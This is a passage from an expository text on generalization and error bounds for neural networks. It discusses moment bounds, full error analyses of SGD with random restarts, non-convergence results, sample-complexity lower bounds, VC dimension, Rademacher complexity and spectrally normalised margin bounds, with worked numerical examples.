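For 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), p = ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. Some moment bounds, including the Monte Carlo estimate, hold only for p ≥ 2, and ln(1/δ) falls below 2 when δ exceeds 0.135. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2026) instead uses p = ln(e²/δ), which is at least 2 for every δ.

How fast the norm grows with p determines the shape of the tail. A norm that grows like √p gives a margin that grows like √ln(1/δ), as in Hoeffding's inequality. A norm that grows like p gives a heavier tail, with a margin that grows like ln(1/δ). Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) prove in *Sharper bounds for uniformly stable algorithms* that tail bounds of this shape for all δ and the corresponding moment bounds for all p imply each other, up to constant factors. Proofs about stable algorithms, whose output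 changes little when one training example changes, often bound moments first and convert them to tail bounds at the end.

The constant factors can still matter. For a fixed classifier tested on 10,000 new examples, the Monte Carlo estimate followed by Markov's inequality gives a margin of 7.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.4 points.

For the worst-case gap, by contrast, converting the L^p bound to a high-probability bound barely loosens it. Proposition 4.14 gives the same bound for every p up to about 556,000, so we can apply Markov's inequality with that exponent. The factor δ^(−1/p) is then 1.000005 for δ = 0.05 and 1.0004 for δ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound of 15.1 on the mean gap therefore also holds, almost unchanged, at any practical confidence level, though it is vacuous. The covering bound also depends only weakly on δ.

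### Moments, a single δ and bounded losses

A probabilistic bound for a single δ does not limit how large the gap is when the bound fails. If the loss is unbounded, the average gap can be infinite even though the gap is tiny in 95% of draws. Even a bound for every δ does not always guarantee a finite root mean square. For example, if the gap G exceeds t with probability 1/t² for all t ≥ 1, it stays below 10 with 99% probability and has a mean of 2, but its root mean square ‖G‖₂ is infinite. A finite bound on ‖G‖₂ rules out this distribution.

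L^p bounds are also easier to add than probabilistic bounds. By the triangle inequality, the L^p norm of a sum is at most the sum of the L^p norms, whether or not the terms are independent. One can therefore bound the worst-case gap and the optimisation error separately and add the results. Adding two probabilistic bounds also adds their failure probabilities, so each needs a smaller δ. Jentzen and Welti combine strong bounds in this way to bound the overall error of a network trained by SGD with random restarts.

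A bounded loss provides much of this protection automatically. If squared losses lie between 0 and b², G is at most b² in every draw, so all its moments are finite and a bound at even a single δ limits them. For b = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the mean gap is at most 0.15 and the root mean square at most 0.245. The limit on ‖G‖₁₀ is only 0.74, because a 5% chance of a gap of 1 dominates the tenth moment, and tightening this limit requires a smaller δ.

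Without clipping or some other limit on the loss, a proof has to include its own bounds on the moments. *Error estimates for DeepOnets* (2021) provides them for networks that learn maps from functions to functions. Its proof also covers the parameter box and takes the supremum inside the expectation, but it bounds the size of the network's output and its sensitivity to the parameters by random variables with finite moments instead of fixed constants. The proof must then track how fast the L^p norms of these variables grow with p, because an exponent of order D brings in moments far higher than the one in the theorem.

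*Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* (Nguwi and Privault, 2026) also drops the assumption of a bounded loss. It combines moment bounds for the stochastic gradient method with estimates of the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the distribution that produced it. When the test data are independent of the training, the bound falls like 1/√n in any dimension. Otherwise it falls like n^(−1/(d_in + d_out)), where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. With ten inputs and one output, halving this second bound takes 2,048 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for the first.

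## Overall error bounds for networks trained by SGD with random restarts

A guarantee made before training must bound the approximation and optimisation errors as well as the worst-case gap. Jentzen and Welti bound all three for networks trained by SGD from several random starts. To their knowledge, theirs was the first full error analysis of a deep learning algorithm that uses SGD with random initialisation.

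### The algorithm

The procedure reserves n independent examples for comparing candidate networks, and then works as follows.

1. Draw K starting points independently and uniformly from the box [−B, B]^D.
2. Run up to T steps of SGD from each starting point.
3. At certain steps, which must include step 0, compute the empirical risk on the n reserved examples, provided that the parameters are still inside the box.
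4. Return the parameters with the lowest empirical risk found in this way.

The theorem assumes nothing about the data in the mini-batches, not even that they are independent draws. The mini-batches may consist of the reserved examples, so the theorem also covers ordinary gradient descent on a fixed training set. The inputs and labels lie between 0 and 1, and B is at least 2. The regression function f\* must be Lipschitz continuous, changing by at most B times the sum of the absolute changes in the input coordinates.

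### The three terms

Let A be the number of affine layers or the width of the narrowest hidden layer, whichever is smaller. The theorem bounds the L¹ distance between the selected network f̂ and f\*, averaged over the data and the random starts:

E[ ∫ |f̂(x) − f\*(x)| dP(x) ] ≤ dB³/A^(1/d) + B³L(w+1)·ln(en)/n^(1/4) + L(w+1)^L·B^(L+1)/K^(1/(2L(w+1)²)),

where P is the distribution of the inputs. The three terms come from the approximation error, the worst-case gap and the optimisation error, in that order.

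To apply the theorem to the running example, we rescale its inputs to [0,1], assume that f\* satisfies the Lipschitz condition with B = 2, and use all 60,000 examples for selection. The table also gives the values from a sharper version that Jentzen and Welti prove before simplifying the constants.

| Term | Theorem | Sharper version | What halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 71.7 | 53.8 | A 1,024 times as large |
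| Gap | 1,859 | 174 | 16 times as many examples, ignoring logarithms |
| Optimisation, K = 1 | 49.5 million | 14,065 | 2^61,206 times as many restarts |

Both functions take values in [0,1], so their L¹ distance is at most 1 and every entry is vacuous. Jentzen and Welti call the speed of convergence "presumably far from optimal".

The approximation term suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Its exponent is 1/d, so halving the term requires multiplying both the depth and the hidden widths by up to 2^d. In the running example, A is 3 because the network has only three affine layers.

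The gap term has no such exponent, but it falls like n^(−1/4), while the worst-case gap itself falls like n^(−1/2). The sum of the three errors, with the worst-case gap counted twice, bounds the excess risk. The excess risk is the squared L² distance between f̂ and f\*, so bounding the distance itself requires a square root, which halves the exponent.

The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, and the L¹ distance is at most the L² distance. A worst-case gap of 0.005 therefore adds at most 0.01 to the excess risk and at most 0.1 to the L¹ distance. The strong bound of 10.9, the smallest for the running example, would give a gap term of √21.8 ≈ 4.7, which is still vacuous.

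### Why the number of gradient steps is missing

The number of SGD steps, T, does not appear in the bound. Since the procedure always checks step 0, the lowest empirical risk among all the checked iterates is at most the lowest among the K starting points. The proof uses this one inequality to discard the gradient steps, then considers only the starting points.

The same guarantee therefore holds for T = 0, when the procedure picks the best of K random networks. It also holds for a negative learning rate, which the theorem allows and which turns gradient descent into gradient ascent. The bound does not improve however much SGD reduces the empirical risk.

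What remains is the chance that a random start lands near a good parameter setting θ°. A start lies within r of θ° in every coordinate with probability at least (r/(2B))^D. (The worst case is a θ° in a corner of the box.) The chance that all K starts miss is then at most

(1 − (r/(2B))^D)^K,

which becomes small once r is somewhat larger than 2B/K^(1/D). Moving the parameters by r changes the empirical risk by at most 2bΛr, where Λ is the Lipschitz constant from the covering argument. Jentzen and Welti turn this into a strong bound. For every p up to D,

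‖minₖ |R̂(θ₀⁽ᵏ⁾) − R̂(θ°)|‖_p ≤ 4bBΛ/K^(1/D),

where θ₀⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th starting point.

For the running example, the right-hand side is 98.9 million divided by K^(1/11,301). Doubling the number of restarts lowers it by 0.006%, and bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 10^101,655 restarts. The theorem's exponent is even smaller. Taking the square root reduces it from 1/11,301 to 1/22,602, and then replacing D with the upper estimate L(w+1)² = 30,603 reduces it to 1/61,206.

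### An earlier bound and a shallower network

Beck and colleagues had already proved an overall bound for the best of K random networks, without any gradient steps. Their bound is probabilistic and assumes labels without noise, so that Y = f\*(X). For a network with τ layers, counting the input and output layers, and hidden layers of width τ, the probability that the L¹ distance exceeds ε is at most

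exp(−K·(Cτ)^(−τD)·ε^(2D)) + 2·exp(D·ln((Cτ)^τ/ε²) − ε⁴n/C).

The constant C does not depend on K, n, τ or ε. The term with K bounds the chance that no random start is good enough. A start must be within a distance of order ε² of a good setting in all D coordinates, which gives the factor ε^(2D). The term with n is the covering bound for a gap of order ε², so it contains ε⁴.

The network must also be large enough to approximate f\*. For ten inputs in [0,1], a Lipschitz constant of 2 and ε = 0.1, the condition on τ requires about 2 × 10²⁷ layers, each with about that many neurons.

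Jentzen and Riekert (2020), in *Strong overall error analysis for the training of artificial neural networks*, reduced the depth required. Their approximation term is

6dB/min{2^L, hidden widths}^(1/d),

with 2^L where the earlier theorem has L. The approximating network takes a maximum over many sample points xᵢ, each contributing f\*(xᵢ) minus a multiple of the distance from x to xᵢ. Finding the largest of m numbers one comparison after another takes about m layers, whereas a knockout tournament takes about log₂ m.

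With d = 10 and B = 2, lowering the approximation term to 1 requires about 10¹⁹ layers in Jentzen and Welti's theorem and 70 in the later one. The hidden layers must still be about 6 × 10²⁰ wide. For the running example, the new term is larger than the old one, 97.5 instead of 71.7, because its constant is larger when B = 2 and three layers are too few to benefit from the change. The gap and optimisation terms keep their rates in n and K. Jentzen and Riekert state that the rate would be the same without any gradient steps, and they leave open how fast the optimisation error falls as the number of steps grows.

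### Selection on independent examples

Jentzen and Welti use the worst-case gap because SGD may have seen the examples on which they compare the iterates. If the n reserved examples are independent of everything in training, a much simpler argument works. We can then treat the S sets of parameters saved during the training runs as predictors fixed in advance, so the uniform bound for a finite family applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, every saved network's average loss on the reserved examples is within √(ln(2S/δ)/(2n)) of its risk.

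The width, the depth, the number of parameters and the Lipschitz constant no longer appear, and the saved parameters no longer have to lie in the box.

Suppose the running example trains on 50,000 examples and reserves 10,000. With ten restarts and 1,000 saved iterates from each, S is 10,000, and the margin at 95% confidence is 0.025. Saving a hundred times as many iterates would raise the margin only to 0.030. The selected network's risk is at most two margins above that of the best saved iterate, because error on the reserved examples can underestimate the selected network's risk by one margin and overestimate the best iterate's risk by another.

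This replaces the gap term but not the optimisation term, which still depends on the quality of the best saved iterate. If we rely on random starts alone, the bound again depends on the number of parameters, through the number of starts K. The starts are independent of the data, so the union bound applies to them even when we use all 60,000 examples for selection. But an optimisation error of 0.1 requires about 10^101,655 starts. The natural logarithm of that number is about 234,000, which gives a margin of 1.40, close to the 1.48 from the covering argument on its finer grid. A small margin therefore requires SGD to find a good network from a modest number of starts.

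### Networks that SGD cannot repair

Several later papers study whether SGD can do this. Most negative results concern inactive neurons. A ReLU neuron whose output is zero for every input does not affect the loss, so the gradient with respect to its incoming weights and bias is zero and SGD never changes them. The same holds for Adam, a variant of SGD that averages past gradients and adapts the step size for each parameter.

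In *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks*, Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2020) study the same restart-and-select algorithm. They consider starts in which all the weights and biases of some hidden layer after the first are negative. The inputs to such a layer are never negative, so ReLU sets its outputs to zero and the network computes a constant. SGD cannot leave this region, so the network never does better than the best constant prediction.

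If all hidden layers have width h and each parameter starts negative with probability 1/2, the chance that all K starts fail in this way is

[1 − (1 − 2^(−h(h+1)))^(L−2)]^K.

In the running example, only the second hidden layer counts, and all of its 10,100 parameters would have to start negative. The chance of this is about 10^−3,040 for a single start. For a network with 10,002 affine layers and hidden layers of width 3, the chance of failure is 91% per start. For this second network, ten restarts all fail with probability 40%, and a hundred restarts with probability 0.01%.

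Cheridito and colleagues show that, for any fixed number K of restarts, the width and depth can grow in a way that keeps the error from vanishing, no matter how much data or how many steps the algorithm uses. This does not contradict Jentzen and Welti, who let K grow without limit for each architecture before enlarging the network. The networks in the counterexample are extremely deep for their width. At width 10, the theorem's depth condition already requires about 10³⁵ layers.

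### Missing the global minimum

The later results apply to less extreme networks but show only that training misses the global minimum. In *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Jentzen and Riekert (2024) treat ReLU networks with one hidden layer and assume that no network of the given width represents f\* exactly. A network with an inactive neuron then cannot have a risk close to the minimum, since using that neuron would lower the risk. The probability that a random start contains an inactive neuron tends to 1 as the width grows, and therefore so does the probability of missing the global minimum.

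How soon this happens depends on the inputs. Suppose there are ten inputs between 0 and 1, and the weights and biases of the hidden neurons are initialized uniformly between −2 and 2. A neuron is inactive if its bias plus the sum of its positive weights is negative, which happens with probability about 1%. Among 100 neurons, at least one is inactive with probability 64%. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1 instead, the bias has to be negative and larger in magnitude than the sum of the absolute values of all ten weights, and the probability that at least one of 100 neurons is inactive falls to about one in 800,000.

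At a fixed width, restarts raise the chance that at least one start has no inactive neurons. With inputs between 0 and 1, there is only a 1% chance that ten starts of the 100-neuron network all contain an inactive neuron. But at 1,000 neurons, only about one start in 25,000 has no inactive neurons, so the number of restarts would have to grow exponentially with the width. Even without inactive neurons, SGD is not guaranteed to find the global minimum.

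In *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024) extend the result to deep ReLU networks and to the empirical risk, which is the quantity in the optimisation term. The probability that SGD or Adam fails to reach the global minimum tends to 1 at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer widens or the depth increases. This holds for any learning rates and any number of steps, but it assumes that, with probability tending to 1, the network cannot fit the data exactly. Since a wide enough ReLU network can fit any fixed set of distinct inputs, this assumption requires the number of examples to grow with the width.

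For the true risk, Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, drop the condition that the network cannot represent the target. They assume that f\* is not constant and that the activation function is flat on some interval, as ReLU is. They then prove that, for every fully connected architecture with at least one hidden layer, there is a positive probability that training fails to approach the lowest possible risk. They call this conclusion "rather weak" because it does not specify how large the probability is. For sufficiently deep networks, they prove that the probability is close to 1.

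These theorems imply that, with a fixed number of restarts, more gradient steps cannot in general bring the optimisation error to zero. An improved bound that includes T would therefore have to level off at some positive value, and the hope is that this value shrinks as the network grows. The non-convergence theorems do not rule this out, because a local minimum can have almost the same risk as the global one. Jentzen and Riekert cite proofs of convergence to such good local minima, but only for simplified cases, such as one-dimensional inputs with only the biases trained. They also note that heavily over-parameterised networks are an exception, because there are proofs that gradient descent reaches a global minimum for them.

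### Convergence to a critical point

The iterates may not even converge if the learning rate doesn't shrink to zero, as *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2024) shows for Adam and related methods.

For shrinking learning rates, Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026), in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, prove convergence for gradient descent, Adam and ten other methods. They assume that the parameters stay bounded, that every step uses the full gradient instead of a mini-batch, and that the activation function is analytic, which includes softplus and GELU (two smooth relatives of ReLU) but not ReLU itself. The learning rate at step t is of order t^(−ν), with ν above 3/4 and at most 1. The parameters then converge to a critical point, where the gradient is zero, and the difference between the empirical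 risk after T steps and its value at that point is at most

ρ / (1 + 2^(−ν) + … + T^(−ν))

for some constant ρ. This bound does depend on the number of steps. It falls like 1/ln T for ν = 1, and almost like T^(−1/4) for ν just above 3/4. But the theorem gives no value for ρ, and it does not limit how far the risk at the critical point lies above the global minimum.

The assumption of bounded parameters can fail when training goes well. In *SAD Neural Networks*, Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps, with smooth activation functions. They prove that the parameters either converge to a critical point or diverge to infinity while the loss approaches a limit. For polynomial targets and a large enough network and dataset, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite parameters reach zero, and every run that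 starts from good enough parameters diverges. They saw similar behaviour in experiments on real-world tasks. In Jentzen and Welti's procedure, such a run would eventually leave the box [−B, B]^D, and the selection would ignore every iterate outside it, including those with the lowest loss.

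## How many samples any learning method needs

Each bound so far gives a number of examples that is enough for a guarantee, but a sharper proof or a better algorithm than SGD might greatly reduce that number. A lower bound gives a number of examples below which every method fails on some target, regardless of its training procedure or computing power.

If the target can be any function, no number of examples is enough, because the function can take arbitrary values between the sampled inputs. The lower bounds in this section therefore assume that the target is a ReLU network or a function that such networks approximate well. The learner knows which class the target belongs to and sees labels without noise. It may choose the inputs to be labeled, one after another, and may use randomness. SGD on a random sample is a special case of such a learner, so the bounds apply to it too.

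### Two networks that agree on every sample

If two allowed networks have the same output at all n sampled inputs, the learner receives the same data from both and returns the same predictor. If the networks differ by 1 at some other input, that predictor is off by at least 0.5 there for at least one of them.

To find such a pair, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, compare the zero function with a narrow bump. Write ρ(x) for max(x, 0). In one dimension, the function

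M·[ρ(x − y + 1/M) − 2ρ(x − y)]

is zero up to y − 1/M, rises to 1 at y and falls from there on. With d inputs, the network adds up d such functions, one for each coordinate, subtracts d − 1 and applies ReLU. No term exceeds 1, so the result is positive only where all d terms are positive, which is inside a cube with sides of length 2/M. The last layers multiply the bump by as large a factor as the weights allow.

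In the running example, this construction gives a bump of height 1,200/M. With M = 1,200, the bump reaches 1, the full range of the clipped output, and 1,200¹⁰ (about 6 × 10³⁰) of its cubes fit into the box of inputs without overlapping. With fewer samples than cubes, at least one cube contains no sample, and a bump in that cube is zero at every sample. No method can then guarantee a maximum error below 0.5, and predicting 0.5 for every input already guarantees a maximum error of 0.5 without any data.

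Choosing each input based on the labels seen so far does not help. As long as every label is zero, the learner chooses the same inputs as it would for the zero function, and this fixed list misses one of the cubes.

Randomizing the learning method does not help much either. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) gives a short proof for inputs in [0,1]^d. The proof places one bump at a random centre and gives it a random sign. The centre lies within r of one of the n samples, in every coordinate, with probability at most n(2r)^d. For r = n^(−1/d)/4 this is at most 1/2, so a bump of that radius avoids all the samples at least half the time. When it does, the sampled values are the same whether the bump is positive or negative. The learner's expected error is therefore at least half the size of the bump.

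Sampling the target's derivatives, as some methods for differential equations do, does not help because the bump's derivatives are also zero outside its cube.

### Depth and input dimension

A narrow bump can be tall only if the network can be steep, and each additional layer can multiply the slope by up to B·w. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender consider networks with d inputs, L affine layers of width up to 3d and parameters of at most B. To guarantee a maximum error of 1/1024, any method needs

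n ≥ 2^d · B^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. For d = 15, B = 2 and L = 7 this is about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. One more layer multiplies the requirement by 90¹⁵, or about 2 × 10²⁹. The requirement grows exponentially with the depth and with the input dimension.

Tighter limits on the weights reduce these numbers. If the squared weights in each layer sum to at most 4, and so do the squared biases, the requirement in the same example falls to about 7 × 10¹⁵. The requirement still grows exponentially with d, but only for high accuracy. For a maximum error of 0.02, the formula gives less than one sample.

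A simple method divides the box of inputs into small cubes, looks up the target at the centre of each, and predicts that value throughout the cube. Since networks with bounded weights are Lipschitz continuous in their inputs, the maximum error falls like n^(−1/d). Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender show that this matches their lower bound in its dependence on n, B and L, up to a factor that depends on d and on how one measures the weights, so no learning method has a better rate for the maximum error over this class.

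The proof relies on ReLU, which can make a network exactly zero outside a cube. Abdeljawad and Grohs (2023), in *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces*, find a limit of order 1/d on the rate for the squared ReLU as well. Tanh is harder to handle because a tanh network that is zero on a whole region must be zero everywhere. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, instead build bumps whose tails are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. In their example, with 15 inputs, 12 layers of width 45 and weights of at most 2, the maximum error can still be 0.49 after 10⁷¹ samples. They assume that values below 10⁻⁶⁹ count as zero, which is true of 32-bit floating-point numbers but not of 64-bit ones. Even with exact arithmetic, a learner would have to tell apart networks whose sampled values differ by at most 2 × 10⁻⁶⁹.

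### Approximable but not learnable

Many theorems show that the approximation error falls quickly as networks grow, but fitting D weights may take more than about D samples. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, tested this on functions that networks can provably approximate well. Their trained ReLU networks rarely got beyond four correct digits, even for extremely smooth functions, while a polynomial-based method reliably reached six or seven.

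Poor optimisation could explain such a result. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, prove that a gap would remain even with perfect optimisation. They consider all functions that, for every D, some network with at most D nonzero weights approximates to within D^(−α) everywhere. A large α means that small networks are enough. If the networks have at most L layers, with L at least 3, and their weights stay below a fixed limit, the best possible rate for the maximum error is exactly n^(−β) with

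β = (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊L/2⌋),

where ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. However large α is, β stays below 1/d.

When d = 10, L = 3 and α = 9, doubling the number of weights divides the bound on the approximation error by 512, but doubling the number of samples lowers the best guaranteed maximum error by only 6%. If the depth may grow without limit, β is zero, and the guaranteed error does not fall like any power of n.

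Polynomials have no such gap on the classical classes of smooth functions, where the error falls as fast with the number of samples as with the number of coefficients. Networks have one because they can represent a spike at any location with a few weights, but finding the spike takes about as many samples as there are places where it could be.

Knowing more about the target can remove the gap. For analytic functions, Adcock and Dexter prove that a suitable architecture and training procedure match the polynomial method. But the network imitates polynomials, so it also performs poorly where they do, such as on functions with jumps.

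### Average error and maximum error

The rates above are for the maximum error. The L^p distance over inputs gives less weight to rare large errors, especially when p is small. Suppose a predictor is off by h on a set of inputs with probability q and exact everywhere else. Its L^p error is h·q^(1/p), while its maximum error is h for every positive q.

The second column below gives this error for a spike of height 1 on one input in a million. The chance that 60,000 random training examples all miss the spike is 94%. The other columns apply to the functions that networks approximate well, with d = 10.

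| Exponent p | L^p error from the spike | Limit on the rate β | Samples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1.1 | at least 1.9 times as many |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.6 | at least 3.2 times as many |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.2 | at least 32 times as many |
| ∞ (maximum) | 1 | 0.1 | at least 1,024 times as many |

The limits come from Grohs and colleagues, who prove for every p that

β ≤ 1/p + (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊L/2⌋) ≤ 1/p + 1/d.

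Both terms follow from the bump argument. A bump that fits between n samples covers a fraction of the inputs of order 1/n, so its L^p norm contains a factor n^(−1/p). The other term arises because the slope is limited, so a narrower bump must also be lower. For p = 2, the earlier limit of Grohs and Voigtlaender was 1.5 in any dimension.

It is an open problem whether any method can reach the new limit, but for p = 2 the known bounds on the best rate are close. Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that some method achieves a rate of at least 1/(2 + 2/α), which approaches 1/2 for large α, though their proof does not provide an efficient algorithm. With ten inputs and large α, the best rate is therefore between about 0.5 and 0.6. By comparison, the gap term in Jentzen and Welti's theorem shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

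When the inputs are themselves functions, as in operator learning, d is infinite, so the 1/d term disappears. Grohs and colleagues show that the rate is then at most 1/p, and that no guarantee on the maximum error can shrink as a power of n.

In the running example, the number of examples needed depends heavily on the norm used to measure error. Suppose the target is a network of the same architecture and training finds a network that fits the data exactly. By the covering bound, 5.7 billion examples then guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1, with 95% probability. A maximum error below 0.5 requires at least 6 × 10³⁰ examples.

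The 5.7 billion may be far more than necessary, but the lower bounds are too weak to show whether it is. For the same architecture without clipping and with inputs in [0,1], the theorem of Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender implies only that 60,000 samples cannot guarantee a root-mean-square error below about 7 millionths. They point out that a weak result is expected here, because the number of samples needed to learn in the L² norm grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

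### Spikes in trained networks

The lower bounds show that every method does badly on some target, but that target might never arise in practice. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender therefore also trained networks on less contrived targets. In one experiment, they fitted a 22-layer network to 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. The average absolute error was 0.0028, and the maximum error was 0.19, about 70 times as large.

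A larger experiment used 80 target networks with random weights, 40 with one input and 40 with three. The team trained other networks to imitate them from 100 to 100,000 samples, varying the width, batch size and random seed across 8,640 runs. For the best training set-up on its hardest target, the maximum error was clearly larger than the average error, and with one input the maximum error seemed to stop improving as samples were added. In one case with 100 samples, the maximum error was 0.0027 and the average was 0.00024, because the target had spikes between the samples.

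These targets were random and had at most three inputs, so the experiments show a much milder effect than the theorems allow. But the team measured the maximum over about 17 million random inputs, which can only underestimate the true maximum. The experiments do not settle whether typical targets are as hard as the worst ones.

### What an average error leaves open

A small average error limits how often large errors occur. By Markov's inequality, if the average absolute error is 0.01, at most 10% of inputs can have an error of 0.1 or more. The error can still be large at any particular input whose probability is zero or close to it.

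The same problem affects rare groups of inputs. If the average error is e and a group has probability q, the average error within the group can be as large as e/q, up to the largest possible error. A classifier that is wrong for 1% of patients could be wrong for every patient with a disease that affects one in 200. At another hospital where half the patients have that disease, its error rate could then be 50% or more.

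If someone can name a group in advance, they can collect new examples from it and measure the error on them separately. This does not work for a spike in an unknown place. Ruling one out requires knowing how the target and the predictor behave between samples, such as a limit on their slopes, and even that may not be enough in practice. If the target in the running example changes by at most twice the sum of the changes in its ten inputs, it is far less steep than the bump, but a lookup table that guarantees a maximum error of 0.1 would still need about 10²³ entries.

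## Bounds based on weight norms and margins

The covering bound counts every cell of the parameter box, including cells whose networks produce similar outputs on the data. Other measures of richness depend only on the outputs the networks can produce on n inputs, and some don't grow with the number of parameters.

### VC dimension

A family of yes/no classifiers shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some member of the family produces those labels. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension V is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

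*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that V is at most of order D·L·log D for ReLU networks with D parameters and L layers. Some networks reach order D·L·log(D/L), so the bound cannot be lowered much. For the running example, with a threshold that turns its output into a yes or no, the paper's explicit formula gives a V of at most 356,000.

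When n is at least V, the family can label n inputs in at most (en/V)^V ways, and the average worst-case gap in the error rate is at most √(2V·ln(en/V)/n). With V = 356,000, this bound falls below 1 only for more than 1.9 million examples and reaches 0.1 at about 600 million. The covering bound required 52 million, but it relies on the limit on the weights, which does not affect the VC dimension.

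This argument gives no useful bound for a family of functions that shatters the training inputs. This happens even with small networks, because a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of parameters. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, 72 hidden units in a fully connected first layer are enough to make such bounds vacuous, according to *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017).

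### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a family H can fit pure noise. Give each training input xᵢ a random sign sᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the function in H whose values agree best with the signs. The average agreement is

Rad(H) = E[ sup over h in H of (1/n)·Σ sᵢh(xᵢ) ].

A single function has complexity 0, because its agreement with random signs averages to zero. If the functions take the values ±1 and H shatters the training inputs, the complexity is 1. The 1,000 coin-flipping classifiers have a complexity of about 0.32 on 100 examples, because the best of them typically gets 66 right and 34 wrong.

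For losses between 0 and 1, let Rad(ℓ∘H) be the complexity of the family of losses that the predictors in H incur. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2·Rad(ℓ∘H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The last term is only 0.017 for 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, so the complexity decides whether the bound is useful.

The proof uses symmetrisation, which introduces a second sample of n examples from the same distribution. The risk R(h) is the expected average loss on this second sample, so the expected largest value of R(h) − R̂(h) is at most the expected largest difference between the average losses on the two samples. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples leaves the distribution unchanged but flips the sign of the difference between their losses. Each difference can therefore be multiplied by a random sign sᵢ without changing the expectation. Splitting the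 result into one supremum for each sample gives a bound of twice the Rademacher complexity.

This bounds the average of the largest gap over training sets. Changing one example moves the largest gap by at most 1/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality, an extension of Hoeffding's, the gap is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its average with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Applying the inequality again replaces the average complexity with the complexity on the actual training inputs. This adds twice the same error term to the bound, which explains the factor of 3.

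### A linear example

Consider linear predictors x ↦ v·x whose weight vector v has length at most c, on inputs of length at most ρ. The v that best fits the signs points in the direction of Σsᵢxᵢ, so

Rad(H) = (c/n)·E‖Σsᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ (c/n)·√(Σ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ cρ/√n.

The first inequality holds because the products sᵢsⱼ average to zero for different i and j.

With the ten inputs of the running example, ρ is √10. For c = 2 and n = 60,000, the complexity is at most 0.026. Passing the outputs through a loss multiplies the complexity by at most the steepest slope of the loss, which is 2 for the squared loss with clipped outputs. The gap is therefore at most 4 × 0.026 + 0.017 ≈ 0.12. The same bound holds with a million inputs and a million weights, as long as the two lengths stay within their limits. Norm-based bounds for networks are meant to be similarly independent of the number of parameters.

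### Margins

The 0–1 loss jumps from 0 to 1, so its slope is unbounded. Using margins avoids this problem. A network for k classes has k outputs and predicts the class with the largest output. Its margin on an example is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output. If the outputs are 2.0 for "cat", 1.5 for "dog" and −1 for "ship", the margin is 0.5 on a picture of a cat and −0.5 on a picture of a dog.

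The ramp loss is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly at a rate of 1/γ to reach 0 at a chosen margin γ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. It is never below the 0–1 loss, so a bound on the ramp loss also bounds the error rate. However, the ramp loss on the training set also counts examples that the network classifies correctly by a margin of less than γ.

Margins alone are a poor guide to generalization, because multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without changing any prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a valid bound has to divide the margin by a measure of the weights' size.

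### The spectrally normalised bound

The best-known bound of this kind comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. For a ReLU network with weight matrices A₁, …, A_L and no biases, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every margin γ and all weights at once. Up to constants and logarithms,

error rate ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + ρ·S/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

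S = ∏‖Aᵢ‖_σ · [Σ (‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖_row/‖Aᵢ‖_σ)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

- ‖Aᵢ‖_σ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which Aᵢ can stretch a vector. The product of these norms limits how much the network can magnify a change in its input.
- ‖·‖_row is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's rows. Dividing it by the spectral norm gives a rough measure of how many directions the layer uses.
- Mᵢ is a reference matrix fixed before training, such as zero or the identity. Layers that stay close to their reference cost less.
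- ρ is the length of the longest input, and γ is the margin.

The proof covers the outputs the networks can produce on the training inputs, layer by layer, instead of covering the parameter box. The logarithm of the covering number then depends on norms instead of the number of parameters, and it grows only logarithmically with the layer sizes.

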